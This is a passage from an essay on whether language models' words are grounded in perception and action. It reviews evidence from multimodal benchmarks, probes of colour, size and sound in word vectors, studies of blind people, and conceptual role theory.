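Lake and Murphy apply similar reasoning to word vectors. The vector for "knife" is related to the vectors for "blade" and "sharp", words that describe a knife's parts and uses. But the model also represents "blade" and "sharp" only by their relations to other words, and it has no record of what a blade looks like. When someone points at a table, the model cannot label it because the vectors are not linked to visual features.

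People start with perception. Lake and Murphy write that a child almost certainly first hears the word "lion" while looking at a lion or a picture of one. The child can see its shape, colour and face, and nobody has to explain that the face is part of the lion. Lake and Murphy doubt that any description in words could convey what people know about lions' faces. Parents do give verbal instruction later ("Chairs, tables, and sofas are all kinds of furniture"), but by then the child has existing knowledge to connect it to.

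Children may need more than perception to learn what words mean. Bender and Koller cite a study in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. They also mention Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German. This example counts somewhat against the view that perception is what language models lack, because the children could see what was on the screen while they listened. Bender and Koller take it to show that children need interaction with other people, and argue that if children can't learn meaning from form, we should not expect machines to. That inference is weaker, because a method that fails with the amount of language a child encounters may work with hundreds of billions of words.

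In psychology, critics of LSA often argued from embodied theories of concepts. According to the best-known of these, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out in 1999, a concept is a perceptual or motor simulation. Thinking of a knife is partly re-enacting the experience of seeing and handling one. If this is true, a list of numbers learned from text is the wrong kind of thing to be a concept. Supporters and opponents have mostly argued the question by testing whether a model predicts people's word ratings better when it also has information about how things look or feel.

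Lake and Murphy's objection doesn't rely on embodiment. They hold that words point to concepts, which connect to the world, but they leave open what concepts are made of. Even a psychologist who believes that concepts are abstract symbols has to explain how a person recognizes a knife. In Lake and Murphy's view, predicting word ratings more accurately doesn't help explain this, because the ratings don't connect words to anything outside language.

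### Suitcases and umbrellas

The obvious remedy is to train models on pictures as well as text, and by 2020 engineers had built many systems that did this. Lake and Murphy welcomed this work but thought that learning to associate visual patterns with words would not be sufficient. "By their nature," they write, "images do not directly represent functions and goals." A person who knows what a knife is knows things that a photograph of one doesn't show. They know that the blade ought to be sharp, and that a knife with a broken handle is harder to use but still dangerous. They also understand why someone without a knife might open a taped-up box with their keys.

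They anticipated the natural reply that a system could learn from both photographs and text. Photographs may not show what knives are for, but a large collection of text surely contains sentences about dull blades and broken handles, which the system might connect to the photographs. They tested this idea informally on suitcases and umbrellas.

One system they tested captioned pictures using two neural networks. The first turned each region of a picture into a vector, and the second produced a caption word by word, drawing on different regions for different words. The training set included about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, each with five captions written by people. The system did well on new pictures of the same sort, producing captions such as "A couple of cats are laying in a suitcase." But it described a blue car with its hood open as having a suitcase on top,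 and a dresser with open drawers as a piece of luggage.

To test "umbrella", Lake and Murphy used photographs of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. They ran these through ResNet50, an image classifier that scores how well each of 1,000 labels fits a picture. It had recognized all the ordinary umbrellas they showed it, but for the sheltering animals the median rank of "umbrella" was 181st and the best was 42nd. The classifier ranked labels such as "fountain", "hook" and "volcano" higher. The captioning system used the word "umbrella" once, and one of its other captions was "A bird that is sitting on a car". Lake and Murphy concede that a person might not say "umbrella" spontaneously either, but they think anyone would accept the word if asked.

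The classifier's result is weaker evidence than it appears. ResNet50 was trained to give each picture one correct label. It correctly labelled a frog under a leaf "tree frog", but its training gave it little reason to rank the other 999 labels sensibly. It had also learned from no text beyond the labels, so its result doesn't show what text and vision might achieve together. The captions are stronger evidence, because a system that mistakes an open hood for a suitcase has apparently learned little more than a shape, though they cover only a handful of pictures and one system.

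Lake and Murphy contrast this with how children learn the names of new tools and gadgets. Children notice how an object's parts serve its function, and they don't give the same name to a similar object that lacks the part that makes it work. Lake and Murphy suspected that machines would need explicit, structured representations of objects to do the same, though they allowed that training on enough video, or in simulated environments, might also work.

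### What current models see

The leading models now take pictures as well as text, and researchers have tested them on much larger sets of questions that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, some in words only and some with pictures. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

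Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with questions about text and symbols. The 73% is a share of the errors, so it does not mean that models usually misread pictures. The leading models made few errors of any kind on a single try, even though the researchers had built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But the results suggest that visual perception is still the models' least dependable basic ability, and that they cannot easily correct mistakes in it by reasoning.

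Scores are much lower on HumanSightBench, which Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) built from 2,876 questions about pictures. They included a question only if three people answered it correctly, and they removed any that a model could answer without the picture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. The researchers also removed questions that models already found easy, so the score is a poor measure of how well models see in general and is more useful for showing where they go wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling similar-looking things apart and 90% on a small group of questions about recognizing things, but only 27.5% on counting, where no other model did better.

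These failures give the grounding objection only limited support. Someone who miscounts the eggs in a tray still understands the word "egg", and has to know what eggs look like to start counting. It would be a more serious problem for a defender of the models if they still mistook an open car hood for a suitcase. The recognition scores suggest that such mistakes have become uncommon, but they do not show whether a model knows what a suitcase is for.

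In robotics research, an object's affordances are what someone can do with it. A cart, for instance, is movable. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, tested whether models could judge such properties from a picture. One model, CLIP, learned by matching pictures with their captions and represents both as vectors in the same space. The researchers checked whether the picture's vector was closer to the vector for a property such as "movable" or to the vector for its opposite. CLIP was right between 31% and 59% of the time, depending on the set of objects and properties, which is often no better than guessing between two options. GPT-5.4, which combines vision with a large language model, scored between 79% and 85% on the same sets.

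CLIP's result closely matches what Lake and Murphy predicted for a system that only associates visual patterns with words. GPT-5.4's result supports the reply they anticipated, that a model can learn about functions from text and apply that knowledge to images. The comparison is not controlled, because GPT-5.4 differs from CLIP in many other ways, including its ability to reason before answering. After Siva and colleagues trained CLIP further on labelled examples, it reached 94% on the properties it was trained on but only about 61% on new ones, so it had apparently learned particular functions but not a general concept of what things are for.

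*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest modern equivalent of the umbrella test. In its opening example, which is close to Lake and Murphy's, someone has to open a taped box without a knife and can use the serrated edge of a key instead. Each of the 333 tasks gives a model a scene with several objects and a problem that calls for an unusual use of one of them. The model can request a closer view of any object or part before it answers, and it has to name both the right object and the right part. GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 44% of the tasks, but the right object and part in only 19%. The best of the eight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, got both right in 24%.

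These scores are poor, but the test is harder than Lake and Murphy's. They asked whether a system could recognize a leaf as an umbrella when a frog was already sitting under it, while Qian and colleagues ask a model to come up with the leaf. The scoring accepts only the combination of object and part that the task's designers intended, although they deliberately gave some of the other objects similar uses. GPT-5.4 also took a closer look at fewer than two objects on average before answering, so it may have done poorly partly because it answered too soon. But looking longer did not reliably help, and some open models inspected the correct part and then chose something else.

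A small Qwen model's score rose from 16% to 42% after the researchers trained it on 868 other tasks, with none of the same objects, to inspect parts and reject tempting wrong answers. This suggests that the low scores partly reflect bad habits of search and comparison rather than a complete lack of relevant knowledge. But the training examples also contained much information about which physical features allow which uses, so the improvement does not show that the model already had this knowledge. *CreativityBench* (2026), which reports a related test using only words, found that scores soon stop improving as models get larger. Finding a new use for a familiar object is evidently difficult even without pictures, so not every failure on the picture version is a failure of perception.

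### Does a camera answer the objection?

Whether multimodal models answer the grounding objection depends on whose objection it is. Bender and Koller say that if training data include pictures or records of interaction as well as text, a model could learn meaning to the extent that those data reflect what speakers were trying to communicate. A multimodal model that describes a scene correctly is therefore more like an example of what they recommended, and is not a counterexample to their argument. Nor is it a counterexample to Lake and Murphy's thesis, which was only about learning from text.

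This protects the objection but also narrows it. In 2020 it applied to the most advanced language models. Now it applies mainly to models trained on text alone, and the leading models also learn from pictures. Anyone who still claims that a current leading model's words are not tied to perception has to argue that training on pictures does not provide the right kind of connection.

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports that training on images as well as text helps a model use its knowledge of which categories belong to which, such as that a spaniel is a dog, but does not fundamentally change that knowledge. If this holds more widely, a multimodal model may have learned much of what it knows about dogs from text, and vision training may mostly help it use that knowledge. That would be a point in favour of text, but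 it would not show that text alone is enough, since knowing that spaniels are dogs is different from being able to recognize a spaniel by sight.

Giving a model a camera makes no difference to Searle's Chinese Room argument. A camera delivers numbers, and the person in the room could process those by rule too, without knowing that they came from a picture of a knife. So no result on a visual test could refute the argument, and people who find it convincing will say that the models still understand nothing. Those who reject it will do so for other reasons.

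Harnad's position is in between, and it has become more demanding. He already warned in 1990 that attaching peripheral devices to a symbol system does not by itself solve the problem, because picking out what symbols refer to is most of what thinking involves. But the solution he sketched then dealt mainly with the senses. A system would learn from examples the visual features that separate horses from everything else. Training a network to label millions of pictures correctly looks quite similar, and by that standard a good multimodal model has gone some way toward grounding "horse".

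In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad argues that grounding a word directly takes more than sensing the things it names. The learner must also be able to act on them, and to learn by trial and error to do "the right thing with the right kind of thing". A learner who has grounded enough words this way can get the rest indirectly, from definitions. Research on dictionaries suggests that as few as 1,000 words might be enough to define all the others. Harnad says language models have not grounded even these. He calls what they do "cheating", because they find patterns in an enormous body of text by people whose words were grounded. He allows that a chatbot, like a dictionary, can teach a person the meaning of a new word if the person already understands the words in the explanation.

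The figure of 1,000 words makes the problem look more manageable than the dictionary story did, because nobody has to ground "inflation" or "Tuesday" by acting on them. It also makes the objection depend heavily on the requirement of action. If learning to recognize things from pictures were sufficient, a multimodal model might well have its 1,000 words already and could then learn the others from text, as Harnad says people do. But it is not obvious that action is necessary for each word. Most people have only ever looked at lions, usually in a book or on a screen. Harnad could reply that they have handled plenty of other things and know from definitions how lions differ from cats. That reply is reasonable, but it makes action a requirement on the learner as a whole rather than on each word.

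A milder view is that grounding comes in degrees. Bender and Koller themselves use the phrase "partial grounding" for computer code that includes tests. Code normally comes with no record of what it does when it runs, but tests state what result a program should give for a certain input. A learner that knew how to interpret them would have a weak link between the code and its behaviour. Bender and Koller also agree that a learner can pick up more facets of meaning as it gets more kinds of information besides text. Lake and Murphy say that machines that see and act might well have some kind of semantics, though they doubt that it is much like a person's.

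The test results fit the view that grounding comes in degrees better than they fit a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-5.4 can usually tell from a picture whether something is movable, and it finds the useful object in a cluttered scene almost half the time, but it often can't say which part of the object would do the job. However, treating grounding as a matter of degree means giving up the clean argument from principle. If a few tests within a large body of code count as partial grounding, then captions, recipes and descriptions of photographs might count too, and even a model that has never seen a picture could have words with some connection to the perceived world.

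## How much of the perceived world can be recovered from text

If captions and recipes can tie words to the perceived world a little, researchers can try to measure how much. Text probably carries some of what people perceive, because the people who wrote it could see, hear and touch. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The moon's path contains clues to the gravity that produced it, just as text contains clues to the human concepts behind it. They also mention a mathematical result showing that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varies in many dimensions. They conclude that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could get from text.

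There is equally good reason to expect gaps. Most violins are brown, but people who write about them hardly ever say so, and they are more likely to mention the colour of a white or electric blue one. Researchers call this reporting bias. It affects some features more than others, and *Probing the Conceptual Space of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2023) gives shape as an example of a feature that text rarely expresses. In 2021 Cory Paik and colleagues collected people's judgments about the colours of 521 common objects and found that the language models of the time matched the colours mentioned in text better than the colours people see.

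A model could be wrong about violins and still have learned that brown is closer to orange than to blue. Much of the best evidence is about similarity relations like this one.

### Colours, sizes and sounds

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether the vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves. They used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where colours that look more different are farther apart. For each of the 18 most common colour words, the researchers averaged the positions of the samples people had called by that name. They then ranked every pair of words by similarity, once in the colour space and once in a model's vectors, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings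 are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

When every colour word appeared in the same simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.24 with how the colours look. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the vectors reflect how colours look, but only roughly. "Violet" was close to "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" in both the vector space and the colour space, but the order within such groups did not match consistently.

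A second test produced scores that seem more impressive, but it has a problem that the comparison of rankings does not. The researchers trained a linear map, a formula of weighted sums, to predict each sample's position in the colour space from word vectors. With BERT's vectors, it explained about 76 percentage points more of the variation than when they shuffled the positions. The vector for a sample was only an average of the vectors for the names people had given it, so samples with the same names had nearly the same vector. The map could therefore do quite well by learning roughly where the samples called "green" are, whatever numbers made up the vector for "green". This may be why simple counts of neighbouring words scored almost as high as BERT, at 70 to 72 points.

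Abdou and colleagues also looked at why some colour words fit better than others. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", fit worse, and words that describe many different things fit better. How often a word occurred in sentences like "the banana is yellow" made no measurable difference. This suggests that the models learned how colours relate from the whole range of ordinary uses and not mainly from explicit statements, so reporting bias may be less of a problem for colours than for violins.

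Colour is only one property, and a single cosine has to combine all of a word's properties. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, for instance, but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, found a simple way to separate such properties. They subtract the vector for "small" from the vector for "large", which gives a direction through the space, and then measure how far along it each animal lies:

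$$\text{size}(w) = w \cdot (\text{large} - \text{small})$$

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 2) and "large" at (4, 6). Subtracting "small" from "large" would give a size direction of (3, 4). A mouse at (1, 1) would score 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7, a horse at (3, 3) would score 21, and an elephant at (5, 4) would score 31. The researchers actually used vectors of 300 numbers, which a counting method called GloVe had produced from 42 billion words of web text, and they averaged over several pairs of opposites. Nobody trained the method on human ratings.

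They tried 52 combinations of a category and a feature, and had 25 people rate the items in each. The median correlation between the method and the ratings was 0.47, while the ratings of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.94. The results for animals show how uneven the method was:

| Feature of animals | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 |
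| Size | 0.67 |
| Danger | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0.36 |
| Weight | 0.07 |
| Loudness | −0.08 |

The successes extend beyond obvious cases such as whales and mice. When the researchers removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each successful experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and people agreed with each other somewhat less about the remaining items.

The result for weight is strange, since big animals are mostly heavy and the vectors evidently contain information about size. A likely explanation is that "heavy" and "light" have many other uses, as in heavy traffic and light blue, so the line between them is a poor scale for animals. If so, the result doesn't show that the vectors lack information about weight.

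In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and musical instruments, and asked how similar the two were. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings. For each kind of stimulus, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a clarinet sound different from a violin. For pitch and consonants, the two sets of ratings that the researchers collected themselves, GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched each other.

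The loudness and colour results are less surprising than the pitch result. The loudness test used eight tones that differed only in decibels, and tones with similar decibel values sound alike. The colours were given as hex codes such as #FF0000, which web pages often list next to colour names. For pitch, Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as more similar than many notes that are closer together, and the models' ratings showed the same jump at exactly an octave. A model could not get this by comparing numbers, but it could get it from books on music theory. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and harmonic relations.

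They also asked people and models to choose names for the 330 colour samples in English and in Russian, which has separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue. GPT-4 made this distinction when prompted in Russian, even though the hex codes were the same in both languages. But its English names agreed with people's less well than two groups of people agreed with each other (0.59 against 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings). It favoured "turquoise" for 46 samples, while people favoured it for 15.

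Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so its results may not come from text alone. However, its advantage over the older models was about the same for colour as for pitch and taste, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from better training on text.

### Connecting a text model to the world

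If a text-trained model already has the right relations between words, it should need only a few examples to connect those words to something outside language, through the kind of interface that Lake and Murphy allowed for.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3. They represented each direction as a small grid of zeros containing a single 1. They gave the model several grids labelled "north", "east" or "northeast", then asked it to label a grid whose 1 was in the south or west. For colours, they gave it numerical codes and names for six basic colours and 57 others from one region, such as shades of red, then asked it to name colours from other regions, such as shades of blue.

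The obvious worry is that GPT-3 had seen colour codes and grids on the web and was only remembering them. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. They compare this to being lost in the woods: if someone points east and tells you that it is north, you will conclude that south is to the west, because you know how north and south are related. In a rotated world every word has a new place but the relations between the words are the same. In a random world the relations are gone too. GPT-3's first answers were correct this often for words it had not seen in the prompt:

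| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the category's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, south and so on | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The first two columns are nearly equal, which is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on memory. The scores are modest, though the model's top three answers included the right direction 60% of the time, and its wrong colours were much closer to the right ones than random colour names would have been. The scoring was also lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The largest version of GPT-2 did little better than guessing at directions, so the ability appeared only in the much bigger model.

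Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that they could test only what fits into text. Three numbers may be enough to tell colours apart, but a camera outputs far more. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues used images in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They left a text-only language model and an image model unchanged, and trained only a linear map from the image model's output to the language model's input. The combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This is close to a clean test of whether text had already supplied some of the content.

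The most telling condition used an image model trained on pictures alone, with no labels or captions. It conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, just as well as image models that had learned from language. It was worse at conveying the specific kind of animal, such as a hippo or an elephant. The linear map was trained on captioned pictures, so the system had some help in matching words with images. But a linear map can only stretch, rotate and combine its inputs, so it could hardly have worked if the image and language models had organized the world in unrelated ways.

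In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) examined which kinds of text prepare a model for vision. They trained over a hundred small language models on different mixtures of text, attached an image model to each, and gave them all the same further training on pictures. They then tested them on 16 sets of questions about images. The systems differed mainly in the text they were trained on, so the text should account for most of the differences in their scores.

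Descriptions of how things look helped only up to a point. Code, mathematics and science helped more, and adding more of them kept improving scores until they made up about three quarters of the text. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. Average scores for the 30 mixtures in this comparison ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, so the exact proportions do not mean much.

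The kind of ability that carried over matters more for the grounding objection. Scores on questions that required reasoning about a picture rose with the amount of reasoning text, whichever image model the researchers attached. Scores on recognizing things and reading fine detail showed no such pattern and depended more on the image model and the later training on pictures. Learning to program does not teach what objects look like, so much of this transfer is not evidence that text contains perceptual knowledge. The split between reasoning and perception also fits the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, which were mostly perceptual.

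Han and colleagues cite other work more directly about appearance. Text-only models can write programs that draw objects and scenes, and researchers have used such drawings to train image models that worked on real photographs. The text-only models must have learned something about shape to produce drawings useful for this training.

### Do text and images lead to the same representation?

Some researchers think these results have a common cause. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models get larger and learn from more varied data, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. On this view, text and images both reflect the same world, and a good enough learner could work out the structure of that world from either.

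The usual test starts with a collection of captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the 20 other pictures that an image model represents as most similar, and the 20 other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption. They then count how many of these captions belong to the 20 similar pictures. If five do, the picture's score is 5/20, or 0.25.

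Huh and colleagues found that better language models scored higher, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this meant strong agreement plus a lot of noise or poor agreement.

The choice of models and pictures also matters. Han and colleagues use the same measure and average over three image models. One of these learned from captions and another from labelled categories, so part of their agreement with the language models may come from this training on language. Captions that mention a church will also usually belong to pictures of churches, so a language model could score well by grouping things of the same kind, without representing how churches look.

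Even partial agreement between the patterns of similarity in text and pictures bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained on text and unmatched photographs lacks the information to answer questions about a picture. If similar things are close together in both the text and the pictures, the system has some of that information, because it could search for the pairing of words with pictors that makes the two patterns fit. A score of 0.16 does not establish whether the patterns agree closely enough for this to work with real photographs.

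### What blind people know about appearance

Evelina Fedorenko, one of Grand's co-authors, says in the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022) that word statistics are a powerful source of learning about things a person may never have perceived. One way to check this is to study people blind since birth, because what they know about colour has to come mostly from language. They are only loosely comparable to a language model, since they also touch and hear things, move around and talk with others.

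Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind showed a striking understanding of which colours are similar, and Grand and colleagues cite others in which blind people made fine distinctions between verbs of sight such as "look", "see" and "glance". These findings are evidence against the view, held by philosophers since John Locke and David Hume, that a person born blind is unlikely to have any coherent knowledge of colour.

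Researchers disagree about how blind people learn what things look like. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour and to order them by size. The two groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, which sighted people found the easiest property to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers without being told.

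Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that the statistics of language could supply much of this knowledge, since word vectors learned from text also reflect how similar animals look to one another. Bedny's group answered that inference is key for both people and such models. Other critics, Markus Ostarek and colleagues, argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

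All sides in this exchange accept that language conveys a good deal about appearance. They disagree about whether word patterns are enough or the learner has to reason from them. This is hard to settle with word vectors because two birds usually look alike and their names appear in similar sentences. Vectors could therefore correlate with judgments of shape just because they encode which animals are birds. Animals that look unlike their relatives, such as bats and whales, are better test cases.

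In a later study by Bedny's group, blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. The blind participants had learned more about how colour works than about the colours of particular things. Similarly, models trained on text seem to do better with the relations between colours than with the colours of particular objects, such as a violin.

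### Where the match breaks down

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a fair way to judge such evidence. If a text-only model and a model with perception show no measurable difference in what they learn, we have little reason to insist that a theory of the mind include grounding. If they do differ, the two models cannot be equally good theories of the mind, and data from people should show which is better.

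Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people on about 4,442 words, using two large collections of human ratings. Some ratings covered features such as emotion, and others covered how strongly a word is associated with each sense or with movements of parts of the body. The models were most like people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less like them on sensory features, and least like them on motor features.

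Reporting bias may explain part of this pattern. People write much more about how things make them feel than about which muscles they use to push a pram. The model must also answer questions about experiences it has never had, so it can only predict what people would say.

Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual features, as one would expect if the grounding objection is right. Other evidence is mixed. Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour in GPT-4, and Abdou and colleagues, in preliminary tests of two early models trained on images or video, found results much like those of text-only models. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models came closer to people's ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense, but all of them still differed from people more than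 people differed from one another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had designed to handle images and sound as well as text. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of images, but adding other kinds of input evidently does not guarantee more human-like ratings.

A model's ratings may differ from people's even if the model has the relevant knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of sensory and motor features. The model may already have had the information and learned how to express it in ratings, or the human ratings may have supplied missing information that the model then extended to similar words. For example, a high human rating for "kick" could have raised the model's rating for "stamp".

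The newest evidence shows that the gap persists in better models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two psychological experiments with 21 recent models, including leading ones. In such experiments, people list the properties that come to mind for an abstract concept, and many of these are sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. So a model may rate the emotional side of a word much as people do and still not list the same properties when it has to produce them unprompted. The researchers also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found features that correspond to sensation, internal states and social life. This makes it more likely that the models have the information but do not use it as people do.

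Results like these are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the convergence claim. If text alone led to the same representation as perception, the differences should not be concentrated in the senses and movement.

*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares training on images of pages with training on the text extracted from them, and the images consistently gave better results. Pages contain figures, equations and layout, so the comparison doesn't test knowledge about violins or dogs. But it does show that the usual training text leaves out useful information even when its source is a written page.

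### What it proves to decode a feature

If researchers can read size or colour off a model's vectors, the vectors contain information about that property, unless the decoding method supplied it. Researchers can guard against this by using a method too simple to learn much, such as a line between two words' vectors, or by running the same method on scrambled data. But scrambling can mislead, as it did with the colour samples, where it also removed the resemblance between samples with the same name.

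Failing to recover information from word vectors is weaker evidence than succeeding, because a different test might still find it. If Grand and colleagues had tested only weight, they might have concluded that word vectors contain almost no information about how big animals are.

Recovering information from a model's vectors also doesn't show that the model uses it. A scientist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree does nothing with that record. To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the right way, as Scott and colleagues did with ambiguous words. Abdou and Grand did not attempt this. Experiments on behaviour can show that a model uses information, but not what form the information takes. GPT-4's ratings show that it uses some information about pitch, but that information could be something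 like a map of how notes sound or a set of remembered facts about octaves.

Whoever decodes the vectors also supplies their connection to the world. Abdou and colleagues took their colour space from human vision. Grand and colleagues chose "small" and "large" because they knew what the words meant, and nothing in the vectors labels a direction as size. In Patel and Pavlick's rotated colour worlds, GPT-3 did about as well when "red" stood for another colour as when it stood for red. The relations it relied on therefore fitted both worlds, and only the examples in the prompt determined which one the words were about. Whether a rich enough set of relations could settle what a word refers to without examples depends on one's view of meaning.

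## The reply that a word's meaning is its role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill defend language models by arguing that the relations between words matter far more to meaning than the grounding objection allows. They agree that Bender and Koller's octopus could not pick out a coconut on the beach, but they deny that this makes its word "coconut" meaningless. In their view, Bender and Koller assume that reference is the key to meaning but never show it.

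### From postage stamps to conceptual roles

The argument starts with words that mean something without referring to anything. Nobody can point to justice or wit. People can also think and reason about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. For example, San Francisco has no king, but Piantadosi and Hill suggest that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

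Even words for ordinary objects depend less on their referents than one might think. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Someone who knows the word can accept all these as stamps without having considered them before, so the set of things the word refers to can't be what determines the concept.

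The glass stamp and the ants' stamp share a role. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on payment, letters and delivery, and it changes when they do. Once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It holds that a concept gets its meaning from the part it plays in thought, through its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

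The theory also has support in psychology. In 1985 Gregory Murphy, Lake's co-author, and Douglas Medin argued that people organize categories by their theories of a subject and not just by similarity. For example, "prime numbers or apples" sounds like a senseless category unless you know that it lists things to talk about with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm.

The last step goes from concepts to text. People's concepts guide what they write, so the relations between sentences partly reflect the relations between concepts. A model that assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters to have them delivered has learned part of the role of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to show that a network can infer things missing from its data. Its data contain no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around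 the place where one belongs.

They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others, just as colour does. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they enriched the concept of water, but the word already had a meaning. Similarly, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts.

Some of these examples support the conclusion better than others. The postage stamp example shows that knowing a word is not knowing a list of its referents, but Lake and Murphy say the same about "dog". "Perpetual motion machine" has no referent, but "motion" and "machine" do, and Harnad could say that the phrase gets its meaning from them, as "zebra" can from "horse" and "stripes". So the examples show that a term can have meaning without a referent of its own, but they leave open whether a whole vocabulary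 could have meaning without any referents.

Much of the evidence about models is also less direct than the theory needs. It concerns how vectors are arranged, including how colour words align with colours, whereas a conceptual role depends mainly on what follows from what. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, but an inference may hold in only one. If Rex is a spaniel, then Rex is a dog, but Rex may be a dog without being a spaniel. Two close vectors are compatible with either inference, both or neither, so evidence of a model's conceptual roles has to come from the conclusions it draws.

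Piantadosi and Hill, like Lake and Murphy, tie a word's meaning to a network of concepts. The two pairs disagree about how much meaning is left if that network has no connections to seeing and doing.

### The reinterpretation problem

Suppose someone replaced each word in a model's training text with its own nonsense string throughout, so that "knife" became "blorp" and "cut" became "snerg". The strings would have the same relations to one another as the original words, but those relations wouldn't establish that "blorp" is about knives. In the small table of counts for "knife", "spoon" and "dog", only the labels would change, and every cosine would stay the same. A transformer works with code numbers for pieces of text, so if the nonsense strings were given the old code numbers, training from the same starting point would produce the same model.

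This is less damaging than it looks, because all languages use arbitrary sounds. German speakers, for example, call a knife *Messer*. A conceptual role theorist can say that "blorp" means knife because it has the role of "knife". To seriously challenge the theory, a critic has to keep the relations between words fixed while changing their meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer two ways to do this.

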